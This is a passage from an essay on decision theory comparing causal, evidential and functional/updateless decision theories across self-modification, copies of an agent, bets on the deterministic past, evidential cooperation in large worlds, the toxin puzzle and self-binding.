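In retro blackmail, this requires the agent to have more doubt about whether it is real. Suppose the agent expects its counterpart to decline the change. If it is in the researcher's simulation, accepting prevents the blackmail and saves the real agent $100 million. If it is the real agent, accepting costs it an extra $50 million. Accepting is better only if the chance of being simulated is above one third. An agent that knew the researcher had worked out its behaviour with pen and paper might think it much less likely that it was simulated, and CDT would then favour declining again.

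### EDT is unstable too

Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT has a similar problem. Their evidential blackmail case shows it, although they introduce the case for another purpose. There, the researcher asks the trading program for money only if there is no scandal and the program would pay, or if there is a scandal and the program would refuse.

Suppose the program can rewrite itself before any letter arrives and before the researcher studies its code. As calculated earlier, a payer's expected loss is $100.2 million and a refuser's is $0.6 million. The program knows that it would pay if it kept its present procedure, so under EDT it should spend up to $99.6 million on a version that refuses.

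If the same offer comes after the letter, becoming a refuser is evidence of a scandal and a $150 million loss, while remaining a payer is evidence of a loss of only $100 million. The program therefore declines to be rewritten, and by the same reasoning it would pay almost $50 million to avoid it.

Causal and evidential decision theory change their recommendations at different moments. A causal agent changes its mind when someone copies or reads its code, because from then on it can't influence the copy. This may not matter to an evidential agent. Before the virus appears in retro blackmail, it would accept a change that made it refuse to pay, since accepting would be a sign that the researcher had foreseen the refusal and would not release the virus. It changes its mind when an observation, such as the letter, turns one of its options into bad news. Meacham makes the same point with transparent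 boxes, where an evidential agent wants to be a one-boxer before it looks but takes both boxes after it has seen what is inside.

An evidential agent would therefore write itself a procedure that differs from CDT's successor. The procedure would take account of old correlations as well as new ones, but would treat whatever the agent had observed before the rewriting as settled. Two agents with the same preferences, one starting with CDT and the other with EDT, could improve themselves as much as their theories allowed and still treat the same blackmailer differently.

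An agent that uses updateless decision theory avoids both changes of mind, because it judges policies by the same original probabilities on every occasion and assumes that its choice holds wherever its algorithm runs. Neither a letter nor a copy gives it a new reason to rewrite itself. But whatever theory an agent uses, it would have reason to switch in some worlds, since an official like the one who fines FDT users could fine the users of that theory instead.

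### What instability proves

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that someone who follows the correct decision theory will conclude that they should keep using it. They find it strange to imagine people hiding decision theory textbooks from loved ones for fear that their loved ones would adopt the correct theory and do worse. They grant that one can praise CDT for allowing its users to detect its flaws, but they think a theory is a poor candidate for the standard of rational choice if following it means replacing it as soon as possible. They report that two causal decision theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that it can be rational to be inconsistent over time.

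Defenders of CDT argue that a theory of right acts need not imply that people should adopt it. A causal decision theorist can consistently approve of becoming a one-boxer and disapprove of taking one box, because the two acts have different effects. Moral philosophers call a theory *self-effacing* if it implies that people should not follow it, and Derek Parfit argued that such a theory could still be true.

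Pettigrew's argument that using the true theory can't be impermissible is compatible with this defence, because he and his colleagues make an exception for theories that put their users at a great disadvantage. Being a two-boxer when a predictor is about to read one's mind is such a disadvantage, but that doesn't show that the theory misjudges the act that follows.

Their argument is more damaging to risk-weighted theories. When the investor instructs her broker, nobody is reading her mind, and the instructions affect her only through the stock that the broker buys. She also learns nothing surprising if the stocks come on offer. So under her theory, it is rational to give an instruction in advance but irrational to make the purchase it leads to, and no difference in effects explains why. Buchak and others have defended one reply, that she should choose a strategy first and then stick to it.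 This removes the conflict, but it means her theory no longer governs each choice separately.

Stability, however, is weak evidence that an agent will do well. Meacham imagines a predictor who made its prediction before the agent was born. A causal agent can't influence that prediction by rewriting itself, so it has no reason to give up CDT, and it will probably end up with $1,000. The retro-blackmail victim also keeps its procedure and loses $100 million. CDT doesn't recommend a rival theory in these cases, so any objection to it has to be that its users do badly, and two-boxers already have a reply to that objection.

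Soares and Fallenstein conclude that programmers can't count on an agent to correct all the mistakes in its decision theory, however intelligent it is. A causal agent corrects only the mistakes that it can see from a causal point of view, and it might pay millions to avoid other corrections. So a programmer who thinks it matters how her agent responds to older copies of its code has to settle that in the original program.

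## Correlations with agents and events beyond causal reach

A programmer who acts early enough can follow CDT and still write an agent that cooperates with its later copies, because her choice affects what those copies will do. Acting early doesn't help if the correlated event is too far away for any signal to reach, or happened before she was born. An agent that considers only the effects of its choices will always ignore such a correlation, whether it is choosing an act or a procedure, while one that considers correlations might give it a lot of weight.

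### Whiteboards light-years apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks you to imagine that you are a deterministic artificial agent that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it very far away, and puts the two of you in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and markers. Each of you can either send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for yourself. Light can't cross the distance before you have both chosen, so neither choice can affect the other.

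Whatever you write on your whiteboard, your copy writes on the other one. You couldn't make the two boards differ even if someone offered you $10 million to do it. Tossing a simulated coin wouldn't help, because both coins would land the same way. A random signal from outside the simulation could make the boards differ, but then you and your copy would no longer have identical inputs.

You will therefore get $1 million if you send the money and $1,000 if you don't. Under CDT, you also consider combinations that can't occur. Suppose you are 99% sure that your copy will take the $1,000. Sending is then worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, and taking the $1,000 is worth $11,000. Carlsmith objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure, since an agent who sends the money will receive $1 million. He concludes that CDT is mistaken. He thinks the argument works equally well before and after the copying,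 whereas an agent who follows CDT changes its mind once the copy exists.

A causal agent can't justify cooperating by supposing that it might be the other twin, although it can sometimes justify one-boxing by supposing that it might be the predictor's simulation. Each twin wants money only for itself, so according to CDT, either twin does $1,000 better by taking the money. Carlsmith would still cooperate even if the twins wore different hats and knew exactly who they were, as long as their choices remained strongly correlated.

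Two-boxers can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that you would have had $1,000 more by taking the money, whatever your copy did. A critic can also use Carlsmith's point about impossible outcomes against him. The program is fixed, so if it is going to take the $1,000, it is as impossible for both twins to send the money as it is for only one of them to send it.

Carlsmith answers with *compatibilism*, the view that people can choose freely even if earlier events determine what they choose. Suppose the copying happens on Monday and the choice on Friday. Your state on Monday, together with the program, already settles what you will do. If you are still free to choose on Friday, then in some sense you are free to settle what Monday's state leads to. Someone could store an untouched copy of that state, run it after you have chosen, and watch it make the same choice. You haven't changed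 the past the way you might replace the milk in your fridge with juice, but in a deterministic world you can't change the future that way either, and people still find it worthwhile to make decisions.

He is much less sure what should replace CDT. He leans slightly towards EDT in theory, but finds it hard to accept that an evidential agent pays in cases like evidential blackmail. The agent could instead follow the policy it would have committed to before it learned certain facts, but it would then have to decide which facts to set aside. If it set aside everything it had learned since childhood, it might return to religious beliefs it has since rejected. It may also need to reason from a position where it knows about a predictor's offer but not about some mathematical fact the offer depends on, and it may never have been in that position.

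### The person and the algorithm

Nate Soares, one of the originators of FDT, thinks the whiteboards seem magical only because people take "you" to refer to a single body. In his view, if two minds and their surroundings are identical, there is no further fact about which one is you, and your act happens in both places.

Agents rarely have identical minds, but they may share the part that makes simple decisions. Soares gives the example of a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if they both hunt a stag, but one who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better hunting hares. Two people on opposite sides of a room might do the same short calculation and both go for the stag. In Soares's view, the calculation controls both acts and neither player controls the other. If they also had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing,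 they would probably fail to match, because each drawing depends on too much that only one of them has in mind.

Soares says that wherever and whenever an algorithm runs, it controls what happens afterward. If a predictor worked through your decision algorithm last year, the algorithm controls whether the predictor then filled the box. You, with all your memories, did not exist in the predictor's head, so you don't control the box. The algorithm doesn't control anything that happened before its first run.

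Carlsmith replied that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away ran the same algorithm as he did, he would still feel that he was controlling something else at a great distance. He suspected that the remaining disagreement was mostly about wording.

I think the difference matters more than that, because it affects which choices are correlated. A perfect copy will make the same choice as you even on a whim, but an agent that shares only your method for simple games will match you only when you use that method. If you cooperate because of an argument it has never considered, your choice may be no evidence of what it will do. Soares accepts that someone who is still torn between decision theories brings much more of their own personality to a choice than someone applying a settled rule.

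An agent's choice of decision procedure may not be correlated with distant agents' choices, even if sharing a procedure would make their later acts correlated. Suppose 1,000 distant agents already use a cooperative procedure, and Ana is deciding whether to adopt it. Once she uses it, her acts may match theirs very closely. But if her reasons for adopting it are peculiar to her, adopting it is no evidence that anyone else has done so, and the 1,000 will cooperate whether or not she does.

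### Bets on the past

If the laws of nature are deterministic, a present act can be correlated with the remote past even if nobody has copied or predicted the agent, because the laws and the state of the world long ago together determine what the agent does now. Arif Ahmed uses this against CDT in *Causal Decision Theory and the Fixity of the Past*. Suppose you have to take either Bet 1 or Bet 2, and let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now.

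| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Under CDT, you treat P as a fact about the past with some fixed probability p. Bet 1 is worth 11p − 1 and Bet 2 is worth 11p − 10, so Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is. But you know in advance that P is true if and only if you take Bet 2, so you will lose $1 if you take Bet 1 and win $1 if you take Bet 2. Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends a bet you are certain to lose over one you are certain to win, and that this refutes CDT.

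Schwarz disagrees in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*. He points out that a proposition of this kind is partly about the present. If the past causes you to do something now, you do it, so it isn't clear that the proposition's truth is outside your control. But a different version of the bet avoids this problem.

Elga (2021) does so in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* and adds a bet on the laws themselves. Let D be the claim that certain deterministic laws hold, and suppose you think D more likely than not. Let H be a claim purely about the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, namely that the laws in D would lead from that state to your raising your hand now. You face one of two problems.

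- In *Betting on the laws*, you endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You get 1 if you are right and 0 if you are wrong.
- In *Newcomb on the past*, you get M if H is true, and a smaller amount T if you keep your hand down.

Raising your hand seems obviously right in the first problem, since you think D is probably true. The second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the state of the world in 1900 in place of the prediction. A causal decision theorist should therefore want you to keep your hand down.

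Elga proves that no *suppositional* theory can give both answers. In these theories, which include EDT and most standard versions of CDT, the value of an act is its expected utility on the supposition that you perform it. The letters below stand for the probabilities you might end up with.

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppose you raise your hand | a | b | 0 | c |
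| Suppose you keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, you raise your hand exactly when H is true. In Betting on the laws, raising your hand is worth a and keeping it down is worth d + f, so a has to be greater than d + f. In Newcomb on the past, raising your hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. For keeping it down to be better however small T is, a + b must be no greater than d. But then

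a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a,

which is impossible.

Suppose you are 90% confident in D and 50% confident in H, and you keep your confidence in H at 50% whichever act you suppose you perform. If you suppose that you raise your hand, D must be false in the worlds where H is false, and those worlds have half your probability. If you suppose that you keep your hand down, D must be false in the worlds where H is true, which have the other half. Either way, D has a probability of at most 50%, so endorsing it looks no better than denying it.

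If you instead hold D fixed at 90%, H is at least 90% likely supposing you raise your hand and at most 10% likely supposing you don't. With M at $1 million and T at $1,000, raising your hand is worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down is worth at most $101,000. An evidential agent gets the same figures with a 90% accurate predictor.

### Ways out for causal decision theory

The obvious causal answer is to hold both the past and the laws fixed, since nobody can affect either. But as Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, this causes trouble when one compares acts, because the past and the laws together allow only one. Supposing that you do anything else while both stay the same is inconsistent.

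One could give up one of the verdicts. Elga mentions philosophers who think an agent might have some influence over the laws, and others who would let the past depend on the act in these special cases. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) has the agent leave out any combination of act and causal hypothesis that the laws rule out. An agent that reasons this way would raise its hand in Newcomb on the past but could still take both boxes in many ordinary versions of Newcomb's problem.

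Others try to keep both verdicts by changing how people reason about what would have happened. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) develops an account on which neither the initial state of the universe nor its laws would have been different if you had chosen differently. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests adding impossible worlds to the standard account, which would allow the cells with zeros in Elga's table to have positive probabilities. It would also weaken one complaint about FDT, since causal agents would be reasoning from impossible suppositions too.

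Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's algebra but argues that by the time a causal agent acts, its probabilities will differ between the two problems. She treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. As an agent becomes more confident that it will do something, it becomes more confident that the predictor foresaw that act. The prizes affect what the agent expects to do, so they can also affect how likely it thinks H is.

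In her example, a resident of Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday an excellent predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it foresaw that he would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it foresaw that he would go. Out of habit, he starts out 75% confident that he will stay and that the predictor foresaw this. Under CDT, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. As he settles on staying, the value of staying rises to $10.

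Now suppose a different predictor put $20 in his bank account if it foresaw that he would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus in any case. Going is better by $5 whatever the predictor foresaw, so he takes the bus, and on the way he becomes nearly certain that his account is empty. He has made different choices in the two cases from the same starting point, and this doesn't seem inconsistent. He doesn't face a contradiction if he gets both offers at once either, because the payoffs then add up to a new problem in which neither act is better under every possible combination of predictions. At his original probabilities, staying is worth $22.50 and going is worth $23.75.

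Fusco draws the same conclusion about Elga's bets. The agent may end up confident in H when it bets on the laws and confident that H is false when it faces Newcomb on the past. Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but an agent could still make both starting from the same initial beliefs.

This seems to me a reasonable defence of the agent's consistency, but it doesn't answer Ahmed. Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 at every probability of P, so deliberating for longer won't change a causal agent's mind. It will take Bet 1, become certain that P is false, and lose $1. It will then give the usual defence that Bet 2 would have lost it $10.

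### When would any of this be useful?

People usually care more about how other people have fared than about how atoms were arranged in 1900. Carlsmith imagines someone reading about prison camps in the First World War who hopes that the guards were as kind as the evidence allows. The reader and the guards are all human and may make decisions in vaguely similar ways. Should the reader be slightly kinder today because this would be evidence that the guards were slightly kinder? Some people will say the correlation is too weak to matter, and others will say nobody should try to improve the past at all.

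The most developed proposal for using distant correlations is *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017. It assumes that the universe is very large, perhaps infinite, and contains many agents that reason alike but want different things. Each could spend some of its resources on what the others value. If one does, that is evidence that others will too, and all of them may end up better off by their own values. The agents don't communicate or keep track of who has helped. Supporters distinguish ECL from *acausal trade*, in which each agent typically tries to simulate the other and helps only if the other would help in return.

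Suppose helping costs an agent 4 units, measured by its own values. A million distant agents face a similar choice, and each one that helps produces 0.05 units of something the first agent values. They are each 10% likely to help if it doesn't and 10.01% likely if it does. By helping, the agent can then expect 100 more of them to help, which is worth

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5 units.

After subtracting the cost, helping has an evidential value of 1. Its causal value is −4, because the agent has no effect on any of the others.

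The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation.

| Change in each agent's chance of helping | Expected extra helpers | Benefit | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 percentage points | 200 | 10 | 6 |
| +0.01 | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| +0.008 | 80 | 4 | 0 |
| +0.005 | 50 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.01 | −100 | −5 | −9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma against a single near-copy, the two choices had to match more than 75% of the time for cooperation to be worthwhile. Here, a change of less than a hundredth of a percentage point is enough, because so many agents are involved and their number matters as much as the correlation. With ten million agents, a change above 0.0008 percentage points would make helping worthwhile.

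An agent that isn't sure whether to count such correlations could weigh the theories by how plausible it finds them. If it assigns probability c to EDT and 1 − c to CDT, and measures their values on the same scale, helping is worth 5c − 4, which is positive only if c is above 80%. With ten million agents, the threshold falls to 8%. This is an example of the *evidentialist's wager*, the argument that someone who mostly believes CDT should still often act on EDT because much more is at stake in each choice if EDT is right. The argument assumes that units of value can be compared between theories, which is controversial.

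An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of influencing each of a million others isn't necessarily gambling on a tiny chance of success. If the influences are independent, it can be fairly sure that about 100 more agents will help if it helps than if it doesn't. If they all depend on one unknown factor, there might be a 1 in 10,000 chance that all million agents follow its choice, and otherwise no connection. The expected benefit is 5 units in both cases, but a cautious agent may be willing to help only in the first.

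### Estimating a correlation nobody can observe

To use this calculation, the agent needs to know how much more likely the others are to help if it helps, given everything else it knows. One could in principle estimate this for Ana's predictors from past records, but nobody has records of agents beyond causal reach. Even if someone could observe pairs of these agents, and about 10% of the agents helped, detecting a difference of 0.01 percentage points in how often the second agent helps would take roughly 70 million pairs in which the first agent helped and 70 million in which it didn't.

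The agent could instead study agents within its causal reach. It could test how often people or programs with similar training make the same choice, and how quickly the matches disappear when their backgrounds or goals differ. This would help explain how reasoning produces correlated choices. But it wouldn't show what sorts of reasoners exist elsewhere or how common they are, and the agent would have to extrapolate from strong correlations between similar agents to extremely weak ones between dissimilar agents.

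Two careful evidential agents could therefore disagree about the correlation, and no observation would settle their disagreement. One might think that any intelligent species will eventually discover the same principles of cooperation. The other might think that the deterministic twins match only because someone deliberately made a copy, and that unrelated minds have no comparable connection. Neither view is unreasonable, and whether an agent should help can depend on which one it accepts.

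Thinking about distant correlations can itself weaken them. Carlsmith, following Demski, points out that the more someone's decision depends on unusual decision theory, the less it resembles the decisions of people who have never thought about it. He considers a voter on an isolated island who votes after the polls elsewhere have closed, to get evidence that turnout was high. The vote is at best evidence that other decision theorists voted. If only 1% of the million distant agents reason in the relevant way, the required change for each agent who does rises from 0.008 to 0.8 percentage points.

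### Correlations that point the other way

Some agents may be less likely to help if the first agent does. For example, suppose 600,000 agents are each 0.02 percentage points more likely to help, and the other 400,000 are each 0.01 percentage points less likely. The first group provides 120 more helpers and the second 40 fewer, for a net gain of 80. The benefit is exactly 4 units, so the agent has no reason to prefer helping or not helping. The agent may also be correlated with distant events unrelated to helping. Some of these may be harmful, and the agent could not imagine most of them.

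Supporters of ECL reply that these correlations exist whatever the agent does, so ignoring them is no safer than trying to account for them. This is a fair point, but an agent that can't tell whether the total is positive or negative has no evidential reason to pay 4 units, even if it also has no reason to feel safe about keeping them.

*Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, written in 2023 and published later, argues that these ideas shouldn't change which causes altruists prioritise. In a later preface, the author extends his doubts to other speculative projects that rest on arbitrary best guesses. If he is right, distant correlations are an especially clear example of a broader problem.

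DiGiovanni (2025) raises a more specific problem in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with others who share their values than with those who don't. He thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and probably advanced AIs too.

Suppose the earlier example includes, besides the million strangers, ten distant agents with exactly the first agent's values, each 10 percentage points more likely to help strangers if the first agent does. If it helps, the first agent should then expect one more of the ten to help, a loss of another 4 units by their shared values. This lowers the evidential value of helping from 1 to −3. Correlation with the strangers therefore justifies cooperation only if the benefit from them exceeds the loss from everyone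 with the agent's values making the same sacrifice.

### Self-knowledge and knowledge of others

In Newcomb's problem, self-knowledge had to screen off nearly all of the correlation before an evidential agent would change its choice. Here, the agent needs a change of 0.008 points to justify helping and starts with 0.01, so helping becomes a mistake once self-knowledge screens off just over a fifth of the correlation.

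Ahmed emphasises that EDT depends on an agent's own conditional probabilities and not on statistics about a population. Helpful agents might tend to live in helpful regions of the universe. But if Ana already knows how helpful she is inclined to be, she may learn nothing new about her region by actually helping. For helping to be evidence about her region, the region would still have to be correlated with the way she reaches her decision, and she would have to be uncertain about the result until she had finished deciding.

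Learning about the other agents can have the same effect. If she finds out what they did, her choice no longer gives her evidence about it. A distant intelligence that has already worked out what she will do may likewise have no reason to treat its own choice as evidence about hers. Some supporters of ECL therefore suggest updateless reasoning or consider when an agent should stop learning about others. Updateless reasoning requires a starting point from which to judge policies, which Carlsmith found hard to specify.

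### What the agents have to offer each other

In the calculation, "help" is a single act that everyone understands, but real agents may have very different options and may not agree on what counts as doing nothing. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats the problem as bargaining under incomplete information, in which agents uncertain about each other's values and circumstances have to find a compromise without talking. One proposed solution is a general commitment to benefit the values of everyone taking part. This might be simple enough for different agents to think of independently, even though the resulting acts would vary widely.

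It may also matter whose choices are evidence about whose. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, and they know of no other connections. Some supporters of ECL think Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. If everyone helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie and Bob helps Alice. Alice's choice to follow this policy is evidence that Bob will follow it too.

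Finally, the agents must care about what happens in places they will never see. Each can affect only its own surroundings, so an agent that wants only a comfortable life for itself can neither benefit from distant agents nor help them. The deterministic twins avoid this problem because the million dollars reaches the twin who wants it, whereas in ECL the benefit occurs far away. An agent that values distant outcomes 75% as much as it would value the same outcomes nearby can expect a benefit of only 3.75 units from its million counterparts, less than the 4 units it would have to give up.

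## Following the procedure when another act looks better

An agent that helps distant strangers accepts a sure loss for a benefit it will never see. Agents can face a similar choice even when no distant strangers are involved, because the benefit of a procedure often arrives before the act the procedure requires. By the time the agent acts, it either has the money or doesn't, and a different act would pay more.

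### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983), a billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, the money will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind after that.

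Spohn uses a version with smaller stakes. The reward is $10,000, the toxin causes a few hours of sickness, and you are to drink it at noon tomorrow. A scientist reads your intention from your brain with a device called a "cerebroscope". Suppose the sickness is as bad for you as losing $1,000.

| | Cerebroscope found the intention | Cerebroscope didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Drink at noon | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
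| Don't drink | $10,000 | $0 |

At noon, not drinking is better by $1,000 in both columns, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. But here the reward depends only on your state of mind at midnight, so nobody has to predict what you will do. It would be best to intend to drink and then not drink, but you can already see at midnight that you will have no reason to drink at noon.

On one view, this means that no rational person can earn the reward. You can't sincerely intend to do something if you are sure you won't do it, and a rational person who knows there will be no reason to drink is sure they won't. Pretending doesn't help, because the cerebroscope detects the real intention. The money therefore goes to people who are confused about what they will have reason to do, or who can't foresee their own change of mind.

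Spohn thinks a rational person can earn the prize. The scientist asks for a decision before midnight, and deciding, in Spohn's strong sense, rules out reconsidering. So the choice at midnight is between deciding to drink, which is worth $9,000, and deciding not to, which is worth nothing. At noon the agent empties the glass, or at least tries as hard as possible, since they may gag. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*, which means carrying out a plan even when another act has come to look better.

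Spohn is more confident about this case than about Newcomb's problem, because here the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision.

His account explains why the agent benefits from deciding, but says less about why the agent should stick to the decision at noon, when reconsidering would be beneficial. A ban on all reconsideration would also be dangerous. If a doctor rings at 11 to say that you are allergic to the toxin and it would kill you, you shouldn't drink it. A more sensible resolution is to reconsider only if you learn something that would have changed your decision the night before. This allows you to reconsider after the doctor's call, but not when the money arrives, because you expected it. Ordinary intentions have exceptions like this, so the scientist could hardly object.

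A computer program with stored commitments has no such difficulty. Its list of commitments includes "at noon, drink", and the cerebroscope reads the list at midnight. At noon the program looks up the entry and drinks without comparing its options. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people can do something similar, since a brain is a physical system that can influence its own later states. For example, telling yourself to get up early can be enough to make you do it. But someone who gets up early usually has a reason to be awake, and nobody has a reason to be sick. The post accepts that it is an empirical question how far people could follow such a principle when their lives are at stake.

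### From a good procedure to a good act

If it was rational to form the intention, it might seem to follow that drinking is rational too. Gauthier's method of comparing whole courses of action supports this inference. If the cerebroscope works and you can foresee your own choices, you can either intend to drink and do so, or do neither. The first course leaves you $9,000 better off. You can't intend to drink and then not drink, because you would foresee not drinking and so couldn't form the intention. Someone who judges each act separately can't take the better course, which makes this a poor way to deliberate if the purpose of deliberating is to make one's life go well. Gauthier's farmer, who ends up harvesting alone, has the same problem.

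Parfit replies to this inference with the case of the bomb and the coconut. He calls the islander's position "rational irrationality", meaning that it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally. The islander's disposition to ignore threats benefits him by affecting what the other man does. If the other man threatens him anyway, ignoring the threat gains the islander nothing.

If someone is offered $1 million to take a pill that will make her bang her head against a wall for an hour, she has a good reason to take the pill, but this doesn't make banging her head sensible. A defender of Gauthier could reply that the pill works whatever she thinks, while a procedure works through her own judgement. If she thinks the act is foolish when the time comes, she can stop following the procedure, and if she knows this in advance, she may never have been disposed to follow it.

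One could also accept the inference only in some cases. When the time comes to act, the agent could ask whether following the procedure still leaves it better off than if it had never adopted it. In the problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, you are dying in the desert with no money on you, and a driver who is very good at reading people will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 on arrival. Once you are at the cash machine, you gain nothing more by paying him.

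| Situation | If you follow the procedure | If you had never adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin, after the money arrives | $9,000 | $0 |
| Hitchhiker, at the cash machine | Alive, $1,000 poorer | Dead in the desert |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | −$100 | $0 |

By this test, you should drink the toxin and pay the driver, but you shouldn't pay the predictor whose coin landed tails. The islander may also hand over the coconut, provided he would rather have been enslaved than dead.

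A predictor that knows you use this test will expect you to refuse after tails, so you give up a policy that was worth $4,950 before the toss. The test also doesn't address Parfit's main point. Someone standing in front of the glass can still walk away with $10,000, and it isn't obvious why she should compare drinking with a past in which she never made the plan. The test identifies cases where following the procedure is easier to accept, but it doesn't show that doing so is rational.

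### Would the ability to bind oneself excuse the theory?

The conflict disappears if the agent can bind itself in advance. If you could sign a contract at midnight to forfeit $2,000 unless you drank, you would have an ordinary reason to drink at noon and could sincerely intend to. Meacham distinguishes this kind of binding, which gives the agent extra options, from binding by willpower, which is closer to what Spohn means.

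Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne used the first kind to defend standard decision theory in 2004. They argued that Eve would bind herself to stop after finitely many pieces of Satan's apple if she could. They concluded that her trouble comes from her inability to bind herself and that her decision theory isn't at fault. Meacham states the idea as the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if the result arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

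The principle would strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT. Two-boxers sometimes answer that argument with cases where evidential agents end up poorer than they might have been. Arntzenius imagines ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, each of which the Yankees are 90% likely to win. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

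An evidential bettor backs the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or lose, because she prefers winning $2 to winning $1 and losing $1 to losing $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal bettor ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees every time, and can expect to gain $7.

Under the Binding Principle, this case wouldn't count against EDT, because an evidential bettor who could bind herself would commit to betting on the Yankees before the predictor spoke. She would also commit to taking one box before looking into transparent boxes, so her loss there wouldn't count either. But binding wouldn't help a causal agent whose predictor made its prediction before the agent was born, so that loss still counts against CDT.

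The ability to bind oneself would also help both theories recommend their own use. Among agents that can bind themselves, an evidential agent does as well with transparent boxes as a user of any rival theory, and Eve can keep most of her apple and stay in Eden, so neither would have a reason to switch theories.

A long version of Death in Damascus would provide a further excuse for CDT. A traveller starts between the two cities, an hour from each. In five hours, jackals will come and eat anyone still outside. He walks towards one city until he begins to expect Death there, then turns round and does the same in the other direction. He wastes four hours this way, although he could have foreseen it from the start. If he could bind himself, he would choose a city and keep walking.

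Meacham rejects the principle. Adding an option to bind oneself produces a different decision problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. He compares the principle with a defence of CDT that appeals to randomising. The traveller in Death in Damascus has good reason to want a coin that Death can't predict, but this doesn't help him choose a city if he has no such coin. Omniscience would be useful too, but nobody thinks this excuses a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

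He does accept the weaker claim that a bad result wouldn't count against any particular theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results without binding. Meacham's cohesive decision theory has the agent choose the act it would have wanted to bind itself to, whether or not it could have done so. Unlike Gauthier's and McClennen's proposals, it doesn't require an earlier plan or special willpower. An agent that has never thought about transparent boxes can still work out what it would have committed itself to and take one box.

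This criticism of the principle seems right. Most people have no contract or pill to hand when they need one, and they still have to decide what to do. But the criticism doesn't settle whether the act they would have bound themselves to is now the rational one, since Parfit could raise the same objection to an imaginary commitment as to a real one.

### A criterion of right acts and a procedure for choosing them

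Causal decision theorists often answer that the inference conflates two questions. In 2019, Shlegeris invited questions about his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a centre of research on FDT, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*. In a long exchange there, a participant sympathetic to CDT argued with a defender of FDT about what a decision theory is for.

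The participant sympathetic to CDT distinguished between CDT as a *criterion* for which decisions are rational and CDT as a *procedure* for making them, much as MacAskill did with his chess example. Someone can accept the criterion and still think nobody should use the procedure.

To get from the procedure's poor results to the falsity of the criterion, the participant thought, one would need an argument like this:

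1. Agents that use CDT as a procedure get less over their lives than agents that use certain other procedures.
2. Agents should use whichever procedure will get them the most.
3. So agents should not use CDT as a procedure.
4. If agents should not use a theory as a procedure, the theory is not the correct criterion.
5. So CDT is not the correct criterion.

A causal decision theorist can accept everything up to step 3 and reject step 4, which rules out self-effacing theories. Utilitarians are in a similar position. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill notes that some people could become worse at promoting wellbeing if they learned that utilitarianism is true, for example because they came across as using their friends.

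The defender of FDT replied that CDT then loses much of its appeal. A causal agent is supposed never to knowingly make things worse, but the successor procedure it would adopt does so whenever it leaves $1,000 behind for the sake of a prediction. If the agent is going to give up that principle anyway, it might as well adopt FDT, which the defender thinks would get it more.

The other participant answered that the idea had only ever been attractive as a claim about acts. It seemed obvious to them that an act is irrational if it will definitely make things worse, but far from obvious that it is irrational to commit to a policy that will sometimes require such acts. Anyone who accepts the first claim and grants that such commitments can be rational has to give up step 4. A third participant doubted that people's intuitions are so precise, because "A rational person would not do what will definitely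 make things worse" sounds just as plausible and is about the person as well as the act.

The exchange ended without agreement, and the participant sympathetic to CDT conceded that the choice between these principles seemed to come down to intuition. Both sides thought programmers should build agents that take one box, so the dispute makes little difference to that design choice.

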